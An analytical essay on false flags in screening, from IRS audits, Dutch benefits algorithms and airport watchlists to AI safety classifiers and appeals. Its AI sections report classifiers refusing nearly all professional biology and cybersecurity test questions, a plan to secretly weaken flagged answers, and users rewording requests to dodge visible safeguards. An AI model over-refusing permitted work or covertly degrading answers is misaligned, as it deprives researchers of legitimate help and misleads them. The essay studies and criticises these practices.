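Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so nobody there could have used it to choose whom to audit.

The researchers studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Such estimates are imperfect, so they calculated the gap in two ways that should bracket the true figure, and checked their assumptions against people whose race they knew from other government records.

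GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) cites an estimate that 78% of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. The gap was nearly as wide among claimants alone, so differences in how often people claim the credit explain little of the gap. It also appeared at every level of underreported tax. According to Fortune (2024), Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the credit and faced 43% of the audits of it.

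To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of the agency's random research audits to simulate different ways of choosing which 1.45% of claimants to audit.

| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
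| Largest underreported tax, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest underreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The gap reverses when audits target the largest sums of unpaid tax. The agency's main programme for these audits instead looked for people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to, and the usual mistake was claiming a child who didn't qualify. Black claimants made this mistake more often, perhaps partly because the rules stop people from claiming the child of an unmarried partner, even if they help support the child. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from claimants who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and few of these claimants are Black.

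Prediction errors widened the gap. Selecting claimants for audit by the true amount of credits they overclaimed would have meant auditing Black claimants at 1.9 times the rate of others. Selecting them by a realistic model's predicted amounts would have raised the ratio to 2.6, close to the 2.9 in the agency's actual practice.

The agency had a practical reason for its choice. Checking a claim for a child usually takes a letter and costs about $23, whereas auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370. In the simulations with predicted amounts, targeting all underreported tax found 1.7 times as much of it per audit, but auditing costs rose nearly tenfold. An agency with a fixed budget could therefore find more money with cheap letters. That calculation leaves out the burden on taxpayers. The agency typically freezes refunds until an audit ends, and the people waiting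 for them are often poor.

The letters also distort the outcome test. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the agency usually disallows the claim and records the audit as having found an error. GAO reports that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond, according to the agency's research. Some of these recorded errors must be valid claims by people who moved or didn't understand the letter. They raise the measured precision of audits of Black taxpayers and may lead to more such audits, because the agency uses past results to plan new ones.

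From 2023, the IRS adjusted how its scores use information about where children live and tried out two new selection methods, according to Treasury's Audit Disparities subcommittee (2024). It also audited fewer claimants of the credit. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA), found that the IRS did not yet have results showing whether the gap had narrowed.

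### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims, according to Amnesty International (2021). When the model selected a family, the authority stopped the family's payments and investigated. Officials treated small paperwork mistakes as fraud and demanded that families repay thousands of euros. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded the government had acted illegally and had counted dual nationality as a sign of risk.

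*Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, by the Netherlands' official human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), measured how unevenly the checks fell. The model selected recipients of foreign origin 8.4 times as often as those of Dutch origin in 2014, and 5.7 times as often in 2018. In 2014, officials were also about seven times as likely to label recipients of foreign origin as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents with that label couldn't get a repayment plan based on what their family could afford.

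These ratios compare selection rates, not false positive rates, so they don't show how many of the selected families had done nothing wrong. Some of the difference may reflect income and family type. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the model more often selected people with low incomes, single people and people with another nationality.

Removing nationality from the model would not have solved the problem. The authority also had a simple rule, called "high benefit, high risk", that selected large payments. In 2014, it selected people of foreign origin 5.6 times as often as others. Dutch childcare benefit is higher for families with lower incomes, so the rule also tended to select poorer families.

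The worst damage came after people were flagged. A second check protects innocent people only if it can clear them. If officials count any missing document as fraud, almost every file they open confirms the suspicion, and the model appears precise.

Dutch News (2024) reported 33,335 officially recognised victims of the childcare benefits scandal in January 2024. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, almost half of the victims recognised at an earlier count were born outside the Netherlands. Such totals are disputed, and NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 people who weren't victims. The authorities took more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020, according to Dutch News' *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit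 victims taken into care* (2021), though that doesn't establish how many would have stayed at home without the false accusations. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to show that a fraud model could treat people fairly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, which the city trained on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check scored new welfare applications on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. Applications with high scores went to investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

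Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city gave the code and group totals to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, whose *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes the results for the original model.

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
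|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Applicants without Dutch citizenship fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch citizens fared worse on the fourth because flags on them were more often wrong. These real data show the same conflict as the example with two invented groups. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch citizens and 60% of the others had something worth investigating. But investigators labelled which cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation, so bias may explain part of the difference in base rates.

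The city chose to equalise the second measure, which spreads wrongful investigations evenly over all applicants. To do this, it gave more weight in training to problematic applications from people with Western nationalities and to sound ones from people with non-Western nationalities. In tests, the gap almost disappeared. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, stated before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

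In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, which was the reverse of the original bias. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

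Lighthouse Reports couldn't establish why the bias reversed. More than half of the past cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. That mismatch probably made the threshold too low, but it doesn't explain the direction of the bias. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, a gap of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. If it wrongly flagged 30%, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

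When base rates differ, a screen can't treat groups equally on every measure, but it can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. In the invented example, suppose the screen had started with a false positive rate of 10% in group B and 5% in group A. Cutting group B's rate to 5% would equalise the false positive rates and also raise group B's precision from 7% to 14%, closer to group A's 25%. Fixing one group's treatment can still harm another group. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting widened the gap.

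When Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Abandoning the model therefore returned applicants to a process with a similar bias. The model's failure to reduce investigations was a good enough reason to abandon it, but its bias alone would have justified that only if it was worse than the caseworkers'.

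### People whose work looks like misuse

False flags from AI safeguards also fall unevenly, most visibly by subject. Safety classifiers screen content, so their false flags fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as virologists, toxicologists and security professionals who test systems by attacking them. Outside evaluators have the same problem because they test models with difficult scientific questions.

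*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes evaluators' experience with Claude Fable 5 at its launch. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw requests fall back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the share was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These were exam questions from professional testers, so almost every flag was false if "harmful" means that somebody intended harm.

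An average can almost completely hide a burden that falls on a few users. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%. Most customers would never have noticed the safeguard, while a biologist would have found the best model almost unusable. Anthropic's August revision of the biology classifier will have helped with everyday questions more than with professional research.

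This inequality has a better justification than the ones at airports and tax offices. A question about making a virus more infectious is more dangerous than one about a holiday, whoever asks it, and a classifier that flagged both subjects equally would be useless. This justifies concentrating flags on dangerous subjects, but it doesn't show that everyone who works on those subjects has to be flagged equally. Exemptions for vetted professionals would help those who can get them and leave the burden on students, freelancers and scientists at small institutions.

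### Dialect, language and identity

A classifier that flags the same request more often because of the user's dialect is much harder to defend. This problem is older than chatbots. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the error came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

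In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether filters for image generators have the same fault. They had an AI model rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones from standard American English into five other varieties of English. The open-source filter NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak.

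The researchers also added random typing errors to the standard prompts, enough to change the text's numerical representation as much as the dialect had. The filter reacted differently to the errors than to the dialect, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the gap. Retraining the filter on equal amounts of standard and dialect text removed the gap, which suggests it had been trained on too little harmless text in dialect.

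The pattern varied by filter. NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Indian English at almost the same rate as those in standard English, and those in Jamaican English only about half as often as in standard English. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged just 0.2% of harmless prompts in standard English. It detected 30.0% of harmful text in standard English, but only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Missing more harmful text in a dialect also burdens its speakers if the filter is supposed to protect them from abuse in that dialect.

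An important weakness of the experiment is that no dialect speaker wrote the prompts. Kim and colleagues had a second AI model translate them back and found that the meaning had survived, but an AI may exaggerate a dialect compared with how people actually type, so the true gaps could be smaller.

The language of a request can also cause errors in both directions. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that existing guard models, AI models that screen requests to other models, caught fewer harmful prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that medium-sized open models tended to block too much in languages other than English, which tests in English would not have shown.

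A classifier may also learn to treat a word for a group of people as toxic if the word appears mostly in abusive training examples, as Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018. They tested for this with sentences that differed only in the identity word. The benchmarks used to rate classifiers can contain the same mistake. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces an open guard model, reports that one English benchmark labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. A classifier that labelled such requests safe would score lower on that benchmark, which would give its developers a reason to make it flag more of them.

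HaloGuard's developers tried to stop their model from treating a non-Latin script as a danger sign, and they publish its false positives and misses by language. An overall rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested had an average refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic. If 2% of that traffic came from a group with a refusal rate of 0.5%, the average would still be 0.05% as long as everyone else's rate was about 0.04%.

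None of these studies tested the classifiers that guard Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Dialect may have little effect on a classifier that looks for technical detail about pathogens, because the dangerous words are much the same in every dialect. Differences between languages seem more likely to cause errors there. Dialect also seems more likely to cause errors in classifiers for threats or violence, where tone and slang matter.

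A small gap in false positive rates would matter more once a company counts flags by account. The harmless user in the earlier example, who sent 20 requests a day, had a 0.4% chance of three or more false flags in 30 days. If the false positive rate is twice as high for users of some dialect, their chance is 2.3%, about six times as high. The company would review, restrict or report far more of these users, even though its classifier made only slightly more errors per request.

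An AI company can look for such gaps more easily than the IRS could, because it doesn't need to know anyone's race. It can have native speakers write the same harmless requests in several dialects and languages and compare how often the classifier flags them. Because every request is harmless, the share flagged is the false positive rate, which avoids the trouble with average precision. This rate is also more useful to compare when harms are as rare as one request in a million, since precision will be tiny in every group. But real groups may also ask about different things, and this test would miss any gaps that result. To find those, the company would have to check how many flagged requests were harmless in a sample from each language.

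## Should people be told that they were flagged, and can they appeal?

People can contest a false flag only if they know about it. But a notice tells attackers that an attempt has failed, which helps them learn what to change. Operators therefore have to decide whether to disclose only the action they took, or also the general reason, the evidence, or the exact rule that raised the flag. Knowing only the action does little to help someone appeal. Many parents in the Dutch benefits scandal knew their payments had stopped but couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong.

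### What a selected passenger can find out

A passenger selected for extra screening in the United States knows about it, because the boarding pass is marked and an officer does the search in person. The passenger isn't told the reason, which may be a watchlist entry, a similar name, some other security rule or random selection. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* explains that the government normally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the list. Officials fear that people who learned they were listed could change their behaviour or destroy evidence, and that disclosure could expose how investigators work.

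Travellers can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, DHS TRIP. Between December 2021 and September 2023, it received roughly 20,000 inquiries from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. Only 289 of them, or 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom screeners had mistaken for someone on it.

| Outcome of the 289 inquiries | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
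| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 | 3% |

Of the 268 who were actually on the list, 36% were removed or moved to a less restrictive part. The rate may be lower for all Americans on the list, because those who complain may have the strongest cases. GAO also notes that some entries are justified at first and become outdated. The high rate among those who complained suggests that many outdated entries stay until somebody complains.

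The secrecy also affects the other 98.5%, whose trouble came from something else, such as random selection. The government's reply neither confirms nor denies that they are on the list, so it can't reassure them. The government doesn't make an exception for them because if it told every unlisted person the truth, anyone who received the vague reply would know they were on the list.

Until 2015 the same policy covered people whom the government had barred from flying altogether. In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 people sued after airlines refused to let them board. In June 2014 Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that the redress process violated their constitutional right to due process, because they couldn't correct mistakes in evidence they weren't allowed to see. Brown didn't require full disclosure, and suggested that the government could instead provide an unclassified summary or show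 the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The government then told seven of the 13 that they weren't on the No Fly List, and introduced a new process the following year. A federal appeals court upheld that process in 2019.

US citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can now ask whether they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, why. They can then submit evidence, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. Nine people asked for this information in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, one had been moved to a less restrictive list and eight cases were still open. The agencies had no overall time limits for redress. GAO recommended setting some, but by August 2025 the agencies had fully carried out only one of its 24 recommendations.

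Confirming that someone is on the No Fly List reveals little, because the refusal at the airport has already made it fairly obvious. The reasons for listing someone are more sensitive, but they are also what an innocent person most needs. In 2004 an FBI agent mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the list by filling in a form incorrectly. It took an eight-year lawsuit to uncover the error. The newer process wouldn't have helped Ibrahim, because she was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

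Wider disclosure looks unlikely for now. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist in January 2025. Beth Williams, a Republican member, dissented on whether to give people more notice. President Trump fired the three Democratic members the same month, leaving Williams as the only active member, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the board still had only one member in April 2026.

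### Reports that banks may not mention

Bank customers get less information than selectees. In the United States, a banker who reveals a suspicious activity report can go to prison for up to five years, and the law protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file. If a bank closes an account after filing a report, it can tell the customer about the closure, but it often gives no real reason, because an honest explanation might reveal that the report exists.

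The justification is that launderers who learn of a report will move their money. But closing the account warns them almost as clearly, so American police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open. Honest customers learn much less from the closure, because they don't know which payment they would need to explain.

American regulators don't publish a regular count of these closures. Banks in Britain closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to figures the Financial Conduct Authority released in 2023. In a review that year, the authority found that the most common reasons were inactivity and concern about financial crime. The totals don't show how many of those customers had done anything wrong.

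The closures may also affect some groups more than others. In a 2022 survey by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, an American research group, 27% of Muslims reported difficulties with banks, compared with 12% of the general public. This is only indirect evidence, since the difficulties included trouble opening an account, and the people surveyed could not know whether a report was involved. Secrecy makes it hard to measure any such disparity and hard for the people affected to appeal.

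Under rules that took effect in April 2026, British banks must give customers with new contracts a specific explanation and 90 days' notice before closing their accounts. The rules make exceptions for suspected serious crime and for explanations that would break the law. Because ordinary customers always get a reason, getting none suggests to flagged customers that they are under suspicion, but they still don't get an explanation.

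A review can still work if the customer can't see the evidence. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, can consider material that a bank provides in confidence. The customer has to argue without knowing the accusation, but someone outside the bank has examined the evidence.

### The safeguard that Fable 5's users couldn't see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with both visible and hidden safeguards. It promised in its launch post to tell users about every fallback to Opus. The post didn't mention the safeguard against helping to build frontier AI models, which Anthropic described in its 319-page system card, where it reports its safety tests.

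*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the original text as saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it wrote, or slightly retraining it. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

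Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) that it restricts this work because it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it hid the restriction so that it could release it quickly with very few false positives. A visible safeguard takes longer because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower.

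A user who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears, so a visible classifier also has to catch the rewordings and will flag more innocent requests as a result. But a hidden false positive wastes much more of the user's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers of 100 people, who each spend two working days looking for the fault in their own code. That wastes 1,600 hours. A visible safeguard that wrongly flags 1,000 people and delays each of them by ten minutes wastes about 170 hours.

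Hiding the safeguard also made its errors hard to correct, since users can't report a false flag they don't know about. The hidden safeguard was probably least effective against its intended targets, because a large AI laboratory can measure how fast Fable's code runs and compare it with another model's. A graduate student would be more likely to trust the answer.

Critics objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research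 while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the limits would hold back people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

Anthropic announced the change a day after the launch. According to the system card's changelog for 11 June, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as the visible safeguards do. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

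By October, Anthropic's help page listed a narrow set of frontier AI development tasks among the visible fallbacks, including distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. This category has some of the fewest false positives, so visibility evidently didn't leave the safeguard unusually inaccurate by Anthropic's standards. But Anthropic hasn't published the false positive rate for either the visible or the hidden version, so it is unclear how much the notices reduced accuracy.

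Making the safeguard visible addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint about power. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also reports the suspicion that Anthropic may simply want to avoid helping its competitors. A notice can't settle whether that is true, but it lets affected customers see what they are losing and take the work to another company, and it lets outsiders test how narrow the restriction is.

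### Appeals against account bans

A ban is much worse for a user than a fallback. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists the possible reasons for a ban only in general terms: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, or breaking its terms of service. Banned users can still export their data, though Anthropic may restrict this after some violations.

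The number of bans Anthropic reported rose from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
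| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the counts or break them down by reason. It may have introduced a less accurate detection method, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to breaches of the usage policy, while Anthropic (2026) added breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. The broader description could account for some of the growth in bans during 2025, but not for the jump in successful appeals in 2026, because the description was the same in both of the last two periods.

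The number of wrong bans can't be calculated from these figures. In the first half of 2026, overturned bans came to about 0.4% of all bans. If only one wrongly banned user in ten appealed and won, the true share of wrong bans would be nearly 4%, or about 420,000 people. Many of the other banned users were probably spammers with hundreds of accounts, who have little reason to appeal each ban.

A low success rate of appeals can mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviewers reject almost everything. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act. Those appeals cover single posts as well as whole accounts, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic is too strict.

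Anthropic's counts also leave out how long an appeal takes. Its help page warns only that replies are slower than normal.

OpenAI publishes less on its main transparency page, which covers government requests and child safety reports but not bans or appeals. Its figures on complaints in the EU are in separate spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access.

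European users of online platforms can also take a dispute to an independent body, but that body may not get to see the content in question. Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that platforms fail to supply the relevant content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. AI companies could easily repeat this failure. A reviewer can judge a ban for dangerous conversations only by reading them, so the company would have to keep them until the appeal was over and let the reviewer see them in confidence, as British banks do with the ombudsman.

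### Which flags to disclose

The earlier rule for acting on a flag can be adapted to notices. Let p be the probability that a flagged person means harm, g the benefit of the notice to an innocent person, and h the extra harm from giving it to a guilty one. Telling people does more good than harm on average if:

(1 − p)g > ph

In the earlier example with 10 harmful requests in 10 million, there were about 500 false flags for every correct one. At that ratio, notices are worth giving unless the harm from telling one guilty user is more than 500 times the benefit to one innocent user. The harm could be that large if the request involves a weapon. But the harm comes only from what the notice tells users beyond what they can already see, which is often very little.

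People should probably be told when a flag visibly changes what they can do, whether through a refusal, a fallback, a paused task, a ban or denied boarding. They should also be told the general category. Someone who asked about a pathogen learns little from the word "biology", but the word helps a person whose uploaded folder was flagged find the page responsible. The score and the exact wording that triggered the flag should stay secret, because an attacker who knew them would need many fewer attempts to avoid being flagged. A ban needs a more specific reason than a fallback does, since the user has more to lose and can't edit a message and carry on.

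People don't need to be told about a flag that leads only to another check. When the first stage of a cascade escalates a request and the second stage clears it, the user has lost nothing, so g is close to zero. The same is true of a bank alert that an analyst closes.

Secretly weakening answers to flagged requests is the hardest practice to defend. It works best where users can't easily check the answer, as in much of biology, so it could waste months of a weapon maker's time. But for the same reason, a wrongly flagged vaccine researcher could also waste months, or publish a false result. A visible refusal also withholds the dangerous help, without misleading anyone.

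With bank reports and referrals to the police, telling a suspect during an investigation could ruin it or put someone in danger, but permanent secrecy means that an innocent person may never be able to correct the record. As a compromise, American wiretap law normally requires a judge to have the people named in the order notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but lets the judge postpone the notice for good cause. Banks could do something similar for customers who lost an account, once the authorities confirmed that no investigation was under way. Notifying everyone named in a report would be harder to justify, because many of them lost nothing and the guilty ones would learn which transactions had looked suspicious.

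## Do programmes for vetted users make screening better?

An appeal can correct a mistaken flag only after the flag has delayed someone. A trusted traveller programme tries to prevent such flags by vetting people in advance and then screening them lightly. It may also help against attackers, because officers who spend less time on vetted passengers can search everyone else more thoroughly. But an attacker who joins, or takes over a member's identity, faces a weaker check.

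Fear of this delayed such a programme in the United States for years, according to ASIS International's *Is It Really Possible to Trust Travelers?* (2011). Officials worried most about the "clean-skin terrorist", a citizen or long-settled immigrant with no criminal record, who would pass any background check.

### When lighter checks catch more attackers

Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, calculated how much infiltration a programme could tolerate before it did more harm than good. Their model, built at the research institute RAND, keeps the total screening effort fixed. More effort per passenger catches more attackers, but with diminishing returns:

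chance of detection = 1 − e^(−r)

Here r is the effort spent on each passenger. Suppose ordinary screening detects 80% of attackers. Travellers who make half of all trips apply to join the programme, and vetting accepts 80% of them, so members make 40% of trips. If officers cut the effort on members by three-quarters and spend all the effort saved on everyone else, each non-member gets 50% more. Detection then rises from 80% to 91% in the ordinary queue and falls to 33% in the members' queue.

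Without a programme, 20 of every 100 attackers would get through. The table shows how far a programme would reduce that number if its background check rejects 70% of the attackers who apply. Each cell assumes that officials cut members' screening by the best amount, up to 75%.

| Share of trips made by people who apply | No attackers apply | 5% apply | 25% apply | 50% apply | All apply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
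| 10% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 11.1 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The formula implies that lighter screening for members can help only if members' share of attackers is smaller than their share of trips. Otherwise, attackers are at least as common among members as among everyone else. In the bottom right cell, members are 30% of attackers and make 40% of trips, so a small gain is possible. In the cell above it, members make only 20% of trips, so the best cut to their screening is zero.

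The bigger the cut, the further members' share of attackers must be below their share of trips. If members make 40% of trips, a 75% cut does more good than harm only if fewer than about 19% of attackers are members. Officials who can't estimate that share should cut less. A better background check, one that rejected 90% of attackers and only 10% of honest applicants, would increase the reduction in the bottom right cell from 0.4 to 6.7.

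Jackson and colleagues capped the cut at 75% because an attacker can also trick or force an honest member into carrying a weapon. In 1986, for example, Nezar Hindawi hid a bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge. Members may also turn to terrorism after they join. Vetting all members two or three times a year would give those who did less time to use their status, but could double or triple the cost per member.

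All of the gain comes from searching other passengers more thoroughly. In one case, travellers making half of all trips apply, as do 25% of attackers, and screening for members is cut by 75%. If officers spend the saved effort on the ordinary queue, 13.3 attackers get through. If the agency keeps the savings, about 23.5 get through, which is worse than having no programme. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) also states that the saved effort must go to screening other passengers, and adds that many people have to join.

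The model's numbers are guesses, since governments don't publish how often screening works. In practice, effort also can't always be increased gradually, because a checkpoint either has a body scanner or it doesn't, and extra officers may have nothing to do. The model also leaves out the possibility that attackers stop coming to the checkpoint as screening improves. But the test of who is in which queue doesn't depend on the exact curve, only on extra effort having diminishing returns.

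### Light screening for people who never enrolled

The Transportation Security Administration began its own programme, PreCheck, in 2011. Passengers in the faster queue could keep their shoes and belts on and leave laptops in their bags. By April 2014, about 5.6 million people were eligible through lists of known travellers, according to Vicinanzo. Jackson and colleagues had estimated that a programme would need to enrol 10–17 million of the most frequent flyers to cover half of all trips.

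The agency filled the gap with people who hadn't applied. It scored all passengers automatically before they travelled and offered the fast queue to those who looked low-risk. From November 2012 it also chose passengers at the airport, through a process called Managed Inclusion. Passengers were picked from the queue at random, watched by behaviour detection officers for suspicious signs, and checked for explosives by a dog team or with a swab. Expedited screening grew by about 300% in October 2013.

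Random selection alone can't pass the test above, because it sends attackers to the fast queue at the same rate as everyone else. Any advantage had to come from the other layers. The behaviour officers belonged to the SPOT programme, whose scientific basis GAO had already questioned, and the dogs and swabs checked only for explosives. Random selection did mean that an attacker couldn't count on being sent to the fast queue.

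In December 2014 GAO reported that TSA had tested each layer separately and judged each one effective, but had never tested the whole process. Those results don't show how many attackers would get past all the layers, because the layers may miss the same people. TSA planned to start testing the whole process in October 2014 but couldn't produce a plan or say which airports it would use. GAO found that by June 2016 TSA had limited Managed Inclusion to airports with dog teams and adjusted its automated scoring, but was still developing plans to test the whole process. These changes cut the number of passengers who got expedited screening by 20%, according to AMU Edge.

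The automated scoring also failed. Homeland Security Today describes a felon whose boarding pass carried the PreCheck mark although the agency had never vetted that person through the application programme or Managed Inclusion. An officer recognised the traveller and told a supervisor, who ordered the officer to do nothing.

GAO's 2014 report also covers the money the TSA expected to save through risk-based screening in fiscal 2015. Savings are a reasonable aim, but money cut from checkpoint spending doesn't pay for better searches of other passengers. According to Skift (2016), a later study favoured PreCheck on both security and economic grounds and credited it with $2 billion a year in extra airline revenue. Airlines and passengers would get that economic benefit even if the programme caught nobody.

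### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies started these programmes mainly because their classifiers were blocking professionals whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for vetted users. It has had three tiers since October 2026, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

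| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | What Anthropic checks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | The above, plus evidence of a genuine testing team | Up to 75 |
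| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

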